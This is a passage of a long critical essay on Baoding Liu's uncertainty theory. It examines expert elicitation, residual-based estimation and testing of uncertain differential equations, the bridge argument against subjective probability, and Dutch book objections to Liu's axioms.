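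Some published numerical methods contain mistakes. The formulas for the more accurate Runge–Kutta method in Liu's 2014 textbook have h² where they should have h, the step size, which makes the method no better than Euler's as the steps shrink. Liu and colleagues combine a Runge–Kutta prediction with a correction step, but the correction adds the growth over the step to a prediction that already includes it. For the equation dX/dt = λX, each step multiplies X by about 1 + 2λh instead of 1 + λh, so the computed path grows at twice the right rate.

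The α-path method can also fail for equations with second derivatives. *High-order Uncertain Differential Equation and Its Application to Nuclear Reactors* refutes an earlier theorem that had extended it to all of them. The counterexample is an object on a spring that receives fading pushes:

d²X/dt² = −X + exp(−t) dC/dt

A constant push first moves the object up, but the spring then swings it back. From about t = 3.9, the supposed 90% path lies below the 10% path for a while, so these curves cannot be quantiles. Both this article and Wang and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring, roughly, that a higher position never reduces the acceleration. A spring violates that condition, but this equation is linear, so the Liu integral directly gives a normal distribution for the position, with standard deviation ∫₀ᵗ |sin(t − s)| exp(−s) ds. The absolute value means that the true 90% quantile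 corresponds to pushes that change direction in time with the spring.

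## From expert judgement or data to a forecast

An α-path is only as reliable as the numbers in its equation, which Liu originally wanted experts to supply. In his textbook, he describes uncertain statistics, a field he started in 2010, as a way to interpret experts' answers rather than historical data. Researchers have since extended the field to recorded series, and many published applications now fit equations to data.

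### Questioning an expert

Liu's questionnaire builds an uncertainty distribution point by point. The expert names a value x that the unknown quantity might take, then gives a belief degree α that the quantity is at most x. The expert chooses which values to discuss and when to stop, because questions fixed in advance might go beyond what the expert knows.

In the textbook's example, Chen and Ralescu asked an expert how far Beijing is from Tianjin. The expert gave a minimum of 100 km, a maximum of 150 km, and belief degrees of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for distances below 120, 130 and 140 km. Joining these five points with straight lines gives an uncertainty distribution with an expected value of 125.5 km, compared with 127 km on Google Earth. One close estimate is weak evidence for the method. Interpolation also gives belief degree 0 to everything outside the stated range, so an expert who names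 too narrow a range, as experts often do, can rule out the true value.

The modeller can instead choose a family of distributions and pick the member closest to the answers. Liu's least-squares method minimises

Σ (Φ(xᵢ) − αᵢ)²

If the manufacturer's expert gives belief degrees of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86 that yearly demand is at most 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units, the best-fitting normal uncertainty distribution is almost exactly N(10,000, 2,000). Wang and Peng's alternative is to match the moments of the interpolated distribution. For the Beijing–Tianjin answers, this gives N(125.5, 12.4).

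Least squares is a poor guide to extreme values. Two experts who give 0.99 and 0.999 for the same high level differ tenfold about how likely demand is to exceed it, but the squared difference between their answers is only 0.00008. The tails therefore depend largely on which distribution family the modeller chose.

The questionnaire also leaves out much of what distinguishes an uncertain measure from a probability. It doesn't include the belief degree that the quantity exceeds x, because that follows from duality. It also has no questions about intervals, so the modeller would not learn that the expert in the three-state example gives the middle range 0.6 instead of 0.5. A subjectivist could use the same answers, unchanged, as probabilities.

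For a Liu process, it would be more useful to use the extra question to ask the expert for belief degrees about total demand over five years as well as over one. If the answers imply a five-year standard deviation near 10,000 units, the expert's beliefs widen as a Liu process does, and if they imply about 4,500, Brownian motion describes them better. This takes a few minutes of the expert's time and checks the assumption that matters most for a long forecast.

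### Combining several experts

If several experts each produce a distribution, Liu takes a weighted average:

Φ(x) = w₁Φ₁(x) + w₂Φ₂(x) + … + wₘΦₘ(x)

The weights sum to 1, and equal weights are the obvious default. Under this rule, disagreement between experts widens the forecast. If one expert's belief is N(8,000, 500) and another's is N(12,000, 500), their equally weighted average has an expected value of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,060, roughly four times that of either expert.

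Wang, Gao and Guo adapted the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, to reduce such disagreement. A facilitator averages the experts' distributions and compares each expert's answers with the average. If any answer differs from the average by more than a set tolerance, the experts see an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons and revise their answers. The process repeats until all the answers are within the tolerance.

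This helps if one expert knows something the others have overlooked. But the stopping rule measures agreement, not accuracy, and the textbook procedure has no way to end if the experts keep disagreeing. If the two experts above compromise on N(10,000, 500), the standard deviation falls from 2,060 to 500 units, even if neither has learned anything about demand. A careful modeller would keep the first-round answers and report how far apart they were.

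### Estimating an equation from a series

Suppose that a forecaster has observations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and wants to choose the parameters of

dX = f(t, X) dt + g(t, X) dC

Over a short step Δt, the equation implies that

(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ − f(tᵢ, xᵢ)Δt) / (g(tᵢ, xᵢ)Δt)

is approximately the average slope of C, which is N(0, 1). The earliest moment method chooses parameters that make these values average 0 and their squares average 1. For an arithmetic Liu process observed once a year, e is then the mean yearly change and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

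Brownian motion gives the same two estimates, because the standard deviations √t and t are equal when t is 1. A forecaster who fits yearly data this way therefore cannot tell the models apart, although their five-year forecasts differ in width by a factor of √5. To tell them apart, the forecaster would have to look at changes over several lengths of time.

The approximation fails when observations are far apart, because f and g can change a lot between them. Yang Liu and Baoding Liu (2022), in *Residual analysis and parameter estimation of uncertain differential equations*, introduced residuals to avoid this problem and applied them to Alibaba's share price, among other examples. For each observation xᵢ, the forecaster restarts the equation at that value and finds the uncertainty distribution of X at the next observation time. The residual is

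εᵢ = Φᵢ₊₁(xᵢ₊₁)

or the model's belief degree that the next value would be no higher than it turned out to be. A residual of 0.98 means that the observation was surprisingly high. If the equation has no explicit solution, a computer can search for the α whose α-path passes through the next observation, halving the range of possible values at each attempt.

If the model is right, each residual follows the linear uncertainty distribution between 0 and 1. The moment method therefore chooses parameters so that the residuals average 1/2, their squares 1/3, their cubes 1/4 and so on, with one equation for each unknown parameter. *High-order Uncertain Differential Equation and Its Application to Nuclear Reactors* also describes a "maximum likelihood" method, which finds the shortest interval that contains about 95% of the residuals and adjusts the parameters until that interval runs from 0.025 to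 0.975. The two endpoints give only two conditions, so this method can fix only two parameters. It has little in common with ordinary maximum likelihood, which multiplies probability densities.

### What the hypothesis test accepts

*Uncertain hypothesis test* introduced a test for regression models, and Liu's school later applied it to differential equations. At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejects an equation if at least 5% of its residuals are below 0.025 or above 0.975, which means at least three out of 60.

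In ordinary statistics, a significance level of 0.05 means that the test rejects a correct model 5% of the time. This test rejects a model when three or more of the 60 residuals fall outside the band. If the residuals were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, that would happen about 58% of the time even when the probabilistic model was correct. In Liu's calculus, the belief degree that a correct model fails is at most 0.05, but the minimum rule gives the same limit for even one residual outside the band, so nothing in the calculus justifies allowing two and rejecting three. Counting residuals and comparing their share with 5% is closer to reasoning about frequencies.

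The test also accepts models that are far too vague. If σ is much too large, all the residuals are close to 0.5 and none falls outside the band. Estimating σ from the residuals' moments usually prevents this, but a forecaster who sets σ by hand can make it far too large and still pass the test.

The test also does not depend on the order of the residuals. Residuals that climb steadily from 0.03 to 0.97 over the whole record would pass, even though they show that the model's forecasts were too high at first and too low later. Anyone using the test should at least plot the residuals against time.

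### Four applications

Wei fitted a mean-reverting equation to 30 values of the Chinese loan interest rate between 1991 and 2020:

dX = (9.1677 − 2.3298X) dt + 0.95 dC

Wei estimated the first two numbers by least squares and set the third without estimating it. Instead of a hypothesis test, Wei reports that all the observations lie between the 1% and 99% paths and concludes that the method is reasonable. The observations cannot all lie between those paths if the printed equation is correct, because its 99% path starts at the first observed rate, 9.72%, and falls towards 4.97%, while six of the later rates are above 9.72% and the highest is 15.30%.

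The reactor study fitted a second-order equation to 61 values of the neutron population N, taken every tenth of a second for six seconds. To protect real data, it used values based on an actual reactor's parameters. The equation has two independent Liu processes, one for disturbances to the share of neutrons that appear with a delay and one for disturbances to the rate of the decay that releases them:

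d²N/dt² = −55.1435 dN/dt + 0.785N − 1.43143 (dN/dt)(dC₁/dt) + (2.96798N − 0.296798 dN/dt)(dC₂/dt)

Only the two noise levels came from the series. Two of the 60 residuals, 0.9875 and 0.9952, were outside the band, and one more would have made the equation fail. The article gives quantiles only for levels above 0.4, so it doesn't give a lower limit for the forecast.

To justify an uncertain equation, the article compares residuals 1 to 21 with residuals 44 to 60 using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples have the same distribution. It concludes that the two groups come from different populations, so the residuals are not random noise in the sense of probability theory. But this comparison leaves out the 22 residuals in the middle, and the p-value calculated from the printed values is only just below 0.05. Comparing the first 30 residuals with the last 30 gives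 a p-value of about 0.34, which is no evidence of a difference. The article also doesn't fit a stochastic equation for comparison.

Liu's school fitted two mean-reverting equations, one uncertain and one stochastic, to the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Chinese yuan, using 91 weekly averages from October 2019 to June 2021. The uncertain equation passed because all 90 of its residuals lay within the band. The stochastic equation failed because the first and second halves of its residuals differed, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

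That is strong evidence against this stochastic equation, but the two models were tested differently. The test of the uncertain equation checked only for extreme residuals, while the test of the stochastic one checked whether the residuals had the same distribution in both halves. The estimation method may also have contributed to the failure, because matching the moments of all 90 residuals ignores their order and can therefore select parameters whose forecasts are too high in one half and too low in the other. A fairer comparison would estimate the stochastic equation by ordinary maximum likelihood and apply both tests to both models.

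COVID-19 produced several models of this kind. Jia and Chen (2020), in *Uncertain SEIAR model for COVID-19 cases in China*, divided the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious, asymptomatic and removed groups, estimated the parameters from Chinese case numbers and predicted the number of active cases. Liu's school also tried to date the start of the outbreak in China by modelling the cumulative number of infections:

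dX = μ(t)X dt + σ(t)X dC

The fitted functions were μ(t) = 0.1101 / (1 + 0.0083 exp(0.2567t)) and σ(t) = 0.0216 / (1 + 0.0034 exp(0.2312t)), with t in days and t = 1 on January 20, 2020. Working backwards from the later counts gave October 17, 2019, plus or minus 36 days, as the date when there was a single case. Limited testing had made the early counts unreliable, so 14 days of the data used in the estimation came instead from a previously fitted growth curve.

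The argument for a Liu process here was that a cumulative count can never fall. With Brownian motion instead, the count on February 18 would have at least a 46% probability of falling over the next millionth of a day. But the Liu process also allows falls. With the fitted values for that date, the belief degree that the count is falling is about 0.10, and the Brownian probability of a fall over a whole day is about 0.12. The Liu process has an advantage over very short intervals, but the data were daily, and neither model rules out a fall.

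Nobody compared uncertain and probabilistic forecasts of the loan rates, the reactor, the exchange rate or the start of the outbreak on later observations that the models had not used. These studies therefore show that researchers can fit uncertain differential equations to data, but give no evidence that the equations forecast better than probabilistic models. Such a comparison would also need a way to score belief degrees against outcomes.

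### Data and Liu's doctrine

Liu reserves probability for cases with plenty of samples and uncertainty theory for cases with only belief degrees, so fitting a Liu process to 91 exchange rates seems to contradict his own rule. His school later answered that the number of observations alone does not determine which theory to use. In their view, a modeller should use probability if the estimated distribution is close enough to the actual frequencies, and uncertain statistics otherwise. *Modeling China’s Per Capita Disposable Income by Uncertain Statistics* accordingly argues from residuals that probability is unsuitable for Chinese incomes.

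This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the 2014 textbook already required the estimated distribution to be close to the long-run frequency. A long record of an economy that keeps changing may contain no stable frequency to estimate. But the answer creates a third case, in which data exist but no expert has stated a belief. The fitted numbers then describe the spread of past observations, and using them as belief degrees about the future still needs to be justified.

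A failed residual test is also weak support for switching to a different calculus. It shows that one stochastic equation is wrong, perhaps because the noise level varies over time or the errors are correlated. A statistician would usually change the equation first. If a reasonable range of stochastic equations also failed, that would suggest the problem lies with probability itself.

Patterned residuals can be consistent with a Liu model because of the minimum rule. If the model is correct, the belief degree that the first 45 residuals are all below 0.5 and the next 45 all above it is 0.5, whereas the probability for independent random residuals is about 1 in 10²⁷. A modeller who accepts the uncertain equation despite such a pattern is consistent, but hardly any pattern in the data can then count against the model.

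### Updating belief degrees

A forecaster also needs a rule for revising belief degrees after learning that an event B has happened. In probability theory, the new probability of A is P(A and B) / P(B). Liu cannot use this formula unchanged, because the results may violate duality. In the three-state example, b has belief degree 0.3, c has 0.2, and "b or c" has 0.4. If the expert learns that "b or c" is true, division gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for b and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for c. These sum to 1.25, but duality requires them to sum to 1 because b and c are now each other's negation.

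Liu therefore uses the quotient only as an upper limit. Duality gives a lower limit, as in the earlier calculation for the Liu process, and the new degree is the value between the two limits that is closest to 0.5. This rule defines the conditional uncertain measure M{A | B} whenever M{B} is above 0, and Liu proves that it satisfies the first three axioms. In the example, the limits are 0.5 and 0.75 for b, and 0.25 and 0.5 for c, so both get 0.5. The expert originally thought low demand more likely than high demand but, after learning only that demand is not in the middle, now considers them equally likely.

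A Bayesian, who updates by conditional probability, would keep the original preference. If b and c have probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2, that ratio remains after the middle state drops out, so their new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Liu's rule discards the ratio even though the news has no bearing on which of the two is more likely. This is a drawback if the manufacturer must now choose between preparing for low demand and high demand, though one could defend it as caution, since both 0.5 and 0.6 are within the limits for b.

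The order in which news arrives can also matter. Suppose there are four possible states, a to d, and an expert assigns belief degrees of 0.1 to b, 0.3 to c, 0.4 to "a or b" and 0.6 to "not d". If the expert learns "a or b" directly, the belief degree of b becomes 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the expert first learns "not d", b gets 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and "a or b" gets 0.5. Learning "a or b" next then raises b to 0.17/0.5, or about 0.33. The expert has the same information in both cases but ends up with different belief degrees, whereas conditional probability gives the same answer in either order.

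Bayesian updating also has a standard way to weigh an expert's judgement against new data. Suppose the manufacturer's expert estimates average yearly demand at 10,000 units, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and yearly sales vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1,000. If both distributions are Gaussian and first-year sales are 12,000, the new estimate of the average is 11,600, with a standard deviation of about 890. The observation gets four times the weight of the expert's estimate because its variance is a quarter as large. This method requires the expert to separate ignorance of the average from yearly variation, which is sometimes difficult.

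Conditional uncertain measure does not justify how Liu's school revises forecasts from data either. The residual method restarts the equation at each observation, with the same distribution for future changes as before. Independent increments justify this for Brownian motion but not for a Liu process, where a surprising change in the past can leave almost no information about the next one, as the earlier example of two yearly changes showed. Restarting the equation is therefore an additional assumption. It makes forecasts usable after a surprise, but only by not applying conditional uncertain measure, Liu's own rule for updating on what has been observed.

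## The bridge argument against subjective probability

Liu accepts the odd results of his minimum rule because he thinks multiplying belief degrees is worse. His main argument is a thought experiment that appears in his 2012 article *Why is there a need for uncertainty theory?* and again in his textbook.

A 90-ton truck has to cross 50 bridges one after another. A bridge collapses if its strength is below 90 tons. The true strengths are independent random values between 95 and 110 tons, so the truck is certain to cross all 50. But nobody has loaded any of the bridges until it broke, so there are no samples, and the decision-maker has to ask an engineer. The engineer says that a bridge's strength is between 80 and 120 tons. Liu spreads the engineer's belief evenly over this range, so the belief degree that a given bridge holds is (120 − 90)/40 = 0.75. Liu then argues as follows:

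1. People usually give ranges that are much too wide, so their belief degrees are far from the frequencies. Here the engineer gives 0.75 to something certain.
2. If belief degrees were probabilities, the belief degree that all 50 bridges hold would be 0.75⁵⁰, or about 0.0000006.
3. That amounts to judging the crossing impossible.
4. Nobody should judge a possible proposition impossible.
5. Belief degrees therefore do not follow the laws of probability.

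The minimum rule gives 0.75 for all 50 bridges, the same as for one. Liu admits this is below the true value of 1, but says the error comes from the engineer and that uncertainty theory has not magnified it.

### Whether experts' ranges are too wide

Liu says that many surveys support the first premise, but the only source he cites is the fourth edition of his own textbook. Psychologists usually study the question by asking people for ranges that should contain unknown quantities with a stated probability, then counting how many of the ranges contain the true value. Most of these studies found the ranges were too narrow.

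Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, asked business students for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, but the students' ranges missed it more than 40% of the time. In later groups, feedback on a first set of questions reduced the misses from about 34% to 19%, still far too many.

Experts often do no better. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,000 forecasts in which financial executives gave 80% ranges for the next year's return on the US stock market. Only 36% of the ranges contained the actual return.

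*Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, by Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke (1976), is the study closest to Liu's example. Seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment on soft clay could be built before it failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it, but all seven engineers were judging the same embankment, so this is weaker evidence than seven misses on unrelated structures.

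Weather forecasters are an exception. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters to give 50% and 75% ranges for the next day's high and low temperatures. The 50% ranges contained about 54% of the temperatures and the 75% ranges about 79%, so both were slightly too wide. Forecasters learn every day how good their last forecast was, whereas bridge engineers almost never find out what load would have made a bridge collapse.

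The form of the question also affects overconfidence. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found much less of it when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer than when they produced a range themselves. Liu's engineer produces a range, and ranges produced this way tend to be too narrow.

Bridge engineers may still be cautious in a way that students and executives are not, because overstating a bridge's strength can kill people. But that caution would lead them to give low estimates, not necessarily wide ranges.

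One engineer with too wide a range is enough for Liu's counterexample, but to recommend the minimum rule as a remedy he needs the first premise to be true in general, because the rule makes matters worse when ranges are too narrow. Suppose the strengths vary independently between 80 and 120 tons, but the engineer says 88 to 112. The belief degree for one bridge is then 22/24, or 0.92. For all 50 bridges, the true probability is 0.0000006, while multiplying gives 0.013 and the minimum rule gives 0.92.

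### One engineer's error affects every bridge

The second premise is the weakest. Multiplying 0.75 by itself 50 times requires the bridges to be probabilistically independent, and Liu simply assumes that a subjectivist would treat them that way. But the engineer is unsure how strong such bridges are, so if the estimate is too low for the first bridge, it is probably too low for the others.

Independence would also mean that the engineer learns nothing from the crossing. After 49 bridges had held, the probability that the last would hold would still be 0.75. A sensible engineer would have concluded well before then that the bridges were stronger than expected.

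In general, probability theory multiplies the probability of each event *given the earlier ones*. Suppose the engineer thinks that some unknown share p of such bridges can carry 90 tons, and gives higher shares more weight, with density 3p². The average share is 0.75, so each bridge on its own still gets 0.75. After k bridges have held, the probability that the next one holds is (k + 3)/(k + 4). The probability that all 50 hold is therefore

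3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × … × 52/53 = 3/53 ≈ 0.057

This is about 100,000 times Liu's product, although the engineer's belief about each single bridge is the same.

The engineer could also be unsure mainly about the design. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the design is sound, in which case every bridge holds, and that otherwise each bridge independently has a one in six chance of holding. The probability that any given bridge holds is still 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75, but the probability that all 50 hold is now 0.70. If the engineer is certain that all the bridges have the same strength but doesn't know what it is, the dependence is perfect and the probability that all 50 hold is 0.75.

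| Model | One bridge | The next bridge, after ten have held | All 50 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bridges | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0000006 |
| Unknown share of strong bridges | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.057 |
| Design probably sound | 0.75 | almost 1 | 0.70 |
| Same unknown strength | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Liu's minimum rule | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The first four rows all use ordinary subjective probability, and the fourth gives exactly Liu's answer. The example therefore counts against assuming independence, not against measuring belief by probability.

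The minimum rule gives the same result as perfect dependence for crossing all the bridges, but not for how the engineer's belief changes along the way. After ten bridges hold, Liu's rule for conditional belief degrees allows any value from 0.67 to 1 for the eleventh and selects 0.67, down from 0.75. Someone who thought a single shared error explained the uncertainty would not lower their belief after seeing ten bridges hold.

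Engineers outside Liu's school have long used probability theory to handle shared errors. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) uses simple examples to show how lack of knowledge makes the failures of different components statistically dependent. In nuclear safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* uses subjective probability to describe epistemic uncertainty. Guidance from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, covers "state-of-knowledge correlation", which arises when, for example, two identical pumps share one uncertain failure rate. An analyst who simulates the plant should draw that rate once and use it for both pumps, because drawing it separately for each would treat one unknown rate as two.

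Some engineers share Liu's wider doubt. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging view that probability should handle variation but epistemic uncertainty may need another method. That view does not specify the method, and it gives no particular support to taking the minimum.

### Possible propositions and very small numbers

Under the principle in the fourth premise, a proposition that might be true should not get a truth value of 0, and one that might be false should not get 1. The product in the bridge example is about 1 in 1.8 million, which is small but not zero, so multiplying does not violate the principle as Liu states it.

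He could strengthen it to forbid assigning extremely small numbers to anything possible, but his own theory would then violate it too. If the manufacturer's yearly demand is N(10,000, 2,000), the belief degree that it exceeds 26,000 units is about 0.0000005, slightly lower than the number he objects to. Demand that high would be very surprising, but it is possible, since new products do sometimes sell that well.

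Even the original principle is too strict if taken literally. Liu accepts a model in which the true strengths are spread evenly between 95 and 110 tons. In that model, the probability that a bridge has any given exact strength is 0, yet every bridge has some exact strength. The engineer's range also gives belief degree 0 to any strength below 80 tons, which violates the principle if a weaker bridge is possible.

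The example is striking because the engineer gives a tiny number to a crossing that is certain to succeed. No rule for combining belief degrees can prevent this if the inputs are bad enough. For example, if the engineer had said that the strengths were between 60 and 88 tons, the belief degree for each bridge would be 0, and multiplication and the minimum rule would both give 0 for the crossing.

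### When 0.75 is dangerously high

Suppose the engineer is right about the frequencies. The strengths vary independently between 80 and 120 tons, so each bridge holds in 75% of trials. On average, 12 or 13 of the 50 bridges are too weak, and a truck would get across all of them about once in 1.8 million attempts. Under the minimum rule, the belief degree that it crosses all 50 is still 0.75.

Liu would answer that this case involves frequencies, so it calls for probability theory. But an engineer without samples can't tell whether "between 80 and 120 tons" describes bridges that differ a lot from one another or similar bridges of unknown strength. This case also undermines Liu's claim that applying uncertainty theory to frequencies only gives a crude answer, because a driver who relied on 0.75 here would almost certainly fall into a river.

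According to the usual account of early reliability engineering, the Germans who developed the V-1 flying bomb at first assumed that it would be as reliable as its weakest part, which is the minimum rule. The missiles kept failing until a mathematician, Erich Pieruschka, pointed out that the reliabilities of many separate parts multiply.

Even with Liu's original bridges and engineer, the better rule depends on the question. The table adds a 115-ton truck, which is too heavy for any of the bridges. It also adds a second event, that at least one bridge can hold the truck. This is the event that matters if the bridges are alternative routes across one river. The engineer's belief degree that a given bridge holds 115 tons is 5/40 = 0.125.

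| Truck | Event | Truth | Independent probabilities | Liu's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tons | All 50 hold | 1 | 0.0000006 | 0.75 |
| 90 tons | At least one holds | 1 | almost 1 | 0.75 |
| 115 tons | All 50 hold | 0 | almost 0 | 0.125 |
| 115 tons | At least one holds | 0 | 0.999 | 0.125 |

Each method is closer to the truth in two of the four cases. Assuming independence gives an answer that is either almost exactly right or almost completely wrong, while Liu's rule is moderately wrong in every case.

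### Using the minimum to correct for caution

Reliability engineers have adopted a version of the bridge argument. In *Uncertainty theory as a basis for belief reliability*, Zeng, Kang and colleagues (2017) consider a system of 2,000 components that fails if any one of them fails. There is no random variation, but the engineers' knowledge is incomplete, and each component's safety margin is three times the standard deviation that represents this incomplete knowledge. Each component therefore has a "belief reliability" of 0.9987. Multiplying the component values gives about 0.07 for the system, which they find counterintuitive because neither the components nor the system is likely to fail. They prefer to use the minimum of the component values, 0.9987, because it compensates for the caution in the component estimates.

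Whether 0.07 is absurd depends on where the errors come from. If 2,000 separate analyses each had a 0.13% chance of missing a fatal flaw, we would expect two or three flawed components, and the system would probably fail. If all the estimates rely on one shared method that may or may not be sound, a probabilist would not multiply the probabilities either.

Taking the minimum is also an odd way to correct for caution. It leaves the estimate for a single component unchanged, however cautious it is, and its effect relative to multiplication grows with the number of components, not the amount of caution. If engineers understate reliability, it would be better to compare their past estimates with the outcomes and correct new estimates before combining them.

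Zeng and colleagues also follow Liu in saying that one may multiply belief degrees only if each is close to the long-run frequency. But accuracy does not justify multiplying them, since two events may always happen together even when their frequencies are known exactly.

### Liu's replies

One of Liu's replies is that subjectivists, in judging whether beliefs follow the laws of probability, check them only against Kolmogorov's axioms and forget the theorem that probabilities from separate spaces multiply. However, that theorem doesn't say that multiplying is right for every pair of questions. If it did, frequencies would break the laws of probability too. For example, one earthquake can damage several similar parts of a nuclear plant, and a report for the NRC on seismic risk deals with this problem of joint failure.

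The bridge example is therefore not evidence against Kolmogorov's axioms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Belief reliability*, question whether Bayesian probabilities should obey these axioms, since these probabilities contain subjective information and are not frequencies. But the example gives no reason to drop additivity, the axiom that uncertain measures relax.

His best reply is practical. An expert who can give one number for a bridge can rarely describe how 50 bridges depend on one another, and analysts who lack that information often multiply the numbers out of habit. The minimum rule at least limits the error. Each bridge either holds or doesn't, so if we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the truth value of "all 50 hold" is the smallest of the 50 truth values. The error in the minimum can then never exceed the largest error in a single belief degree, which multiplication does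 not guarantee. In Liu's example, the engineer is off by 0.25 for each bridge, and the minimum rule is off by 0.25 for all 50.

This makes Liu's claim about not magnifying errors precise, but the guarantee is weak. If one bridge is going to collapse, the engineer's error for that bridge is 0.75, so a belief degree of 0.75 in a crossing that will fail is consistent with the guarantee. If we measure errors against frequencies, as Liu does, the guarantee fails. When each bridge independently holds in 75% of trials, the engineer makes no error about any single bridge, yet the minimum rule is off by almost 0.75 for the crossing. If nothing is known about the dependence between the bridges, the probability that all 50 hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, and the minimum rule gives the most optimistic value in that range.

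The bridge argument is still a good warning against multiplying one expert's belief degrees without first asking whether their errors are shared. The analyst can ask how confident the engineer would be in the eleventh bridge if the first ten had held. An answer of 0.75 supports multiplying, while an answer close to 1 means that the belief in the whole crossing should be much higher than the product. Similarly, the manufacturer can ask the market expert how much they would raise their second-year sales estimate if first-year sales were 2,000 units above the estimate.

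## Betting, Cox's theorem and accuracy: the case for probability

The bridge argument concerns multiplication and does not affect the additivity rule of probability. Subjectivists have three well-known arguments for that rule, based on betting, general requirements on reasoning, and the accuracy of forecasts. Liu answers the first two in an appendix to his textbook.

### The sure-loss argument

Suppose the manufacturer's expert will buy or sell one-dollar tickets at prices equal to their belief degrees, as de Finetti proposed. In the three-state example, the expert gives 0.3 to low demand, 0.2 to high demand and only 0.4 to "low or high". An opponent can then make three trades:

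- sell the expert the ticket on low demand for 30 cents
- sell the expert the ticket on high demand for 20 cents
- buy the ticket on "low or high" from the expert for 40 cents

The opponent collects 50 cents and pays 40. If demand turns out low or high, the opponent owes a dollar on one ticket and receives a dollar on another. If demand is in the middle range, no ticket pays. The expert loses 10 cents in every case. If the expert had priced "low or high" at 60 cents, the opponent would have reversed all three trades and again gained 10 cents. The expert can avoid a sure loss only by pricing it at 50 cents, the sum of the other two prices.

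Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if someone's prices violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets with a sure loss for one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs both results, because a sure loss would be no reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them faced one too.

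### Liu's oddsmaker

Liu denies that an expert should be willing to both buy and sell bets at the same prices. He compares the expert to an oddsmaker and the decision-maker to a bettor. An oddsmaker sells bets but never buys them back at the posted prices, and the prices for all the outcomes of a race usually sum to between 1.1 and 1.3, which leaves the oddsmaker a commission. Liu thinks experts are conservative in a similar way and give too much weight to unlikely events. He considers belief degrees irrational only if the decision-maker can *buy* a set of tickets that guarantees the expert a loss.

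This test still rules out a price of 60 cents for "low or high". By duality, the ticket on "neither low nor high" would then cost 40 cents. The decision-maker could buy it together with the tickets on low and high demand for 90 cents in all and be certain to receive a dollar. But a price of 40 cents for "low or high" seems safe, because the opponent's trades above required the expert to buy two tickets. Liu concludes that a union can cost less than the sum of its parts but not more, which is subadditivity. He also says it is easy to prove that belief degrees that follow his four axioms never expose the expert to a sure loss, but he gives no proof.

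A one-sided test is not unusual. *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, an article on theories that allow different buying and selling prices, notes that the usual definition of avoiding sure loss also considers only bets in favour of the quantities on offer. Liu's difficulty comes from combining the test with duality.

### Buying the opposite ticket

Someone who sells the ticket on low demand for 30 cents gains 30 cents if demand is not low and loses 70 cents if it is. By duality, the ticket on "not low" costs 70 cents, and buying it is the same bet because it brings the same gain and loss. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) states more generally that buying a gamble at some price is the same as selling its negative at the negative of that price. If an event's price and its negation's price always sum to a dollar, the ban on reversing roles therefore has no effect, because a decision-maker who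 can only buy can do everything that one who can also sell could do.

In the three-state example, a is the middle range, b is low demand and c is high demand. The decision-maker buys three tickets from the expert:

| Ticket | Price | Pays if a | Pays if b | Pays if c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, "not high" | $0.80 | $1 | $1 | 0 |
| {a, c}, "not low" | $0.70 | $1 | 0 | $1 |
| {b, c}, "low or high" | $0.40 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
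| Total | $1.90 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

The expert has only sold tickets and still loses 10 cents whatever happens. These trades are the same as the opponent's earlier ones, except that each sale by the opponent is replaced by a purchase of the opposite ticket. The expert's degrees satisfy all of Liu's axioms, so Liu's claim that such degrees never lead to a sure loss is false.

The loss doesn't require a cunning bettor either. Suppose the manufacturer sells guarantees to three dealers and sets the fees using the expert's degrees of belief. One dealer receives $1 million if demand is not high, another if it is not low, and the third if it is not in the middle range. The manufacturer collects $1.9 million in fees and then owes $2 million whatever the demand, even though no dealer knows about the other two contracts.

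Liu's independence makes the loss larger. In the earlier example of a regulator's approval and a supplier's price, each event may or may not happen, which gives four combinations. Each combination has degree 0.5, and so does its opposite. The decision-maker buys a ticket on each of the four opposites, for $2 in total. Exactly one combination occurs, so three of the tickets pay $1 each, and the expert loses a dollar.

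The same thing happens with any two independent events that are neither certain nor impossible. With the earlier degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, the degrees of the four combinations sum to 1.6, so tickets on their opposites cost $2.40 in total and pay $3. A Liu process has this problem by definition, because its increments are independent. An expert whose beliefs follow C(t) gives degree 0.5 to a rise in the first year and 0.5 to a rise in the second. The expert would sell tickets on the opposites of the four combinations for $2 in total, and those tickets are certain to pay $3.

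### Only additive prices are safe

The general proof takes a few lines. Let A and B be events that exclude each other, and suppose the decision-maker buys tickets on "not A", "not B" and "A or B". Exactly two of the three pay, whether A happens, B happens or neither does. By duality the tickets cost

2 − (M{A} + M{B} − M{A or B})

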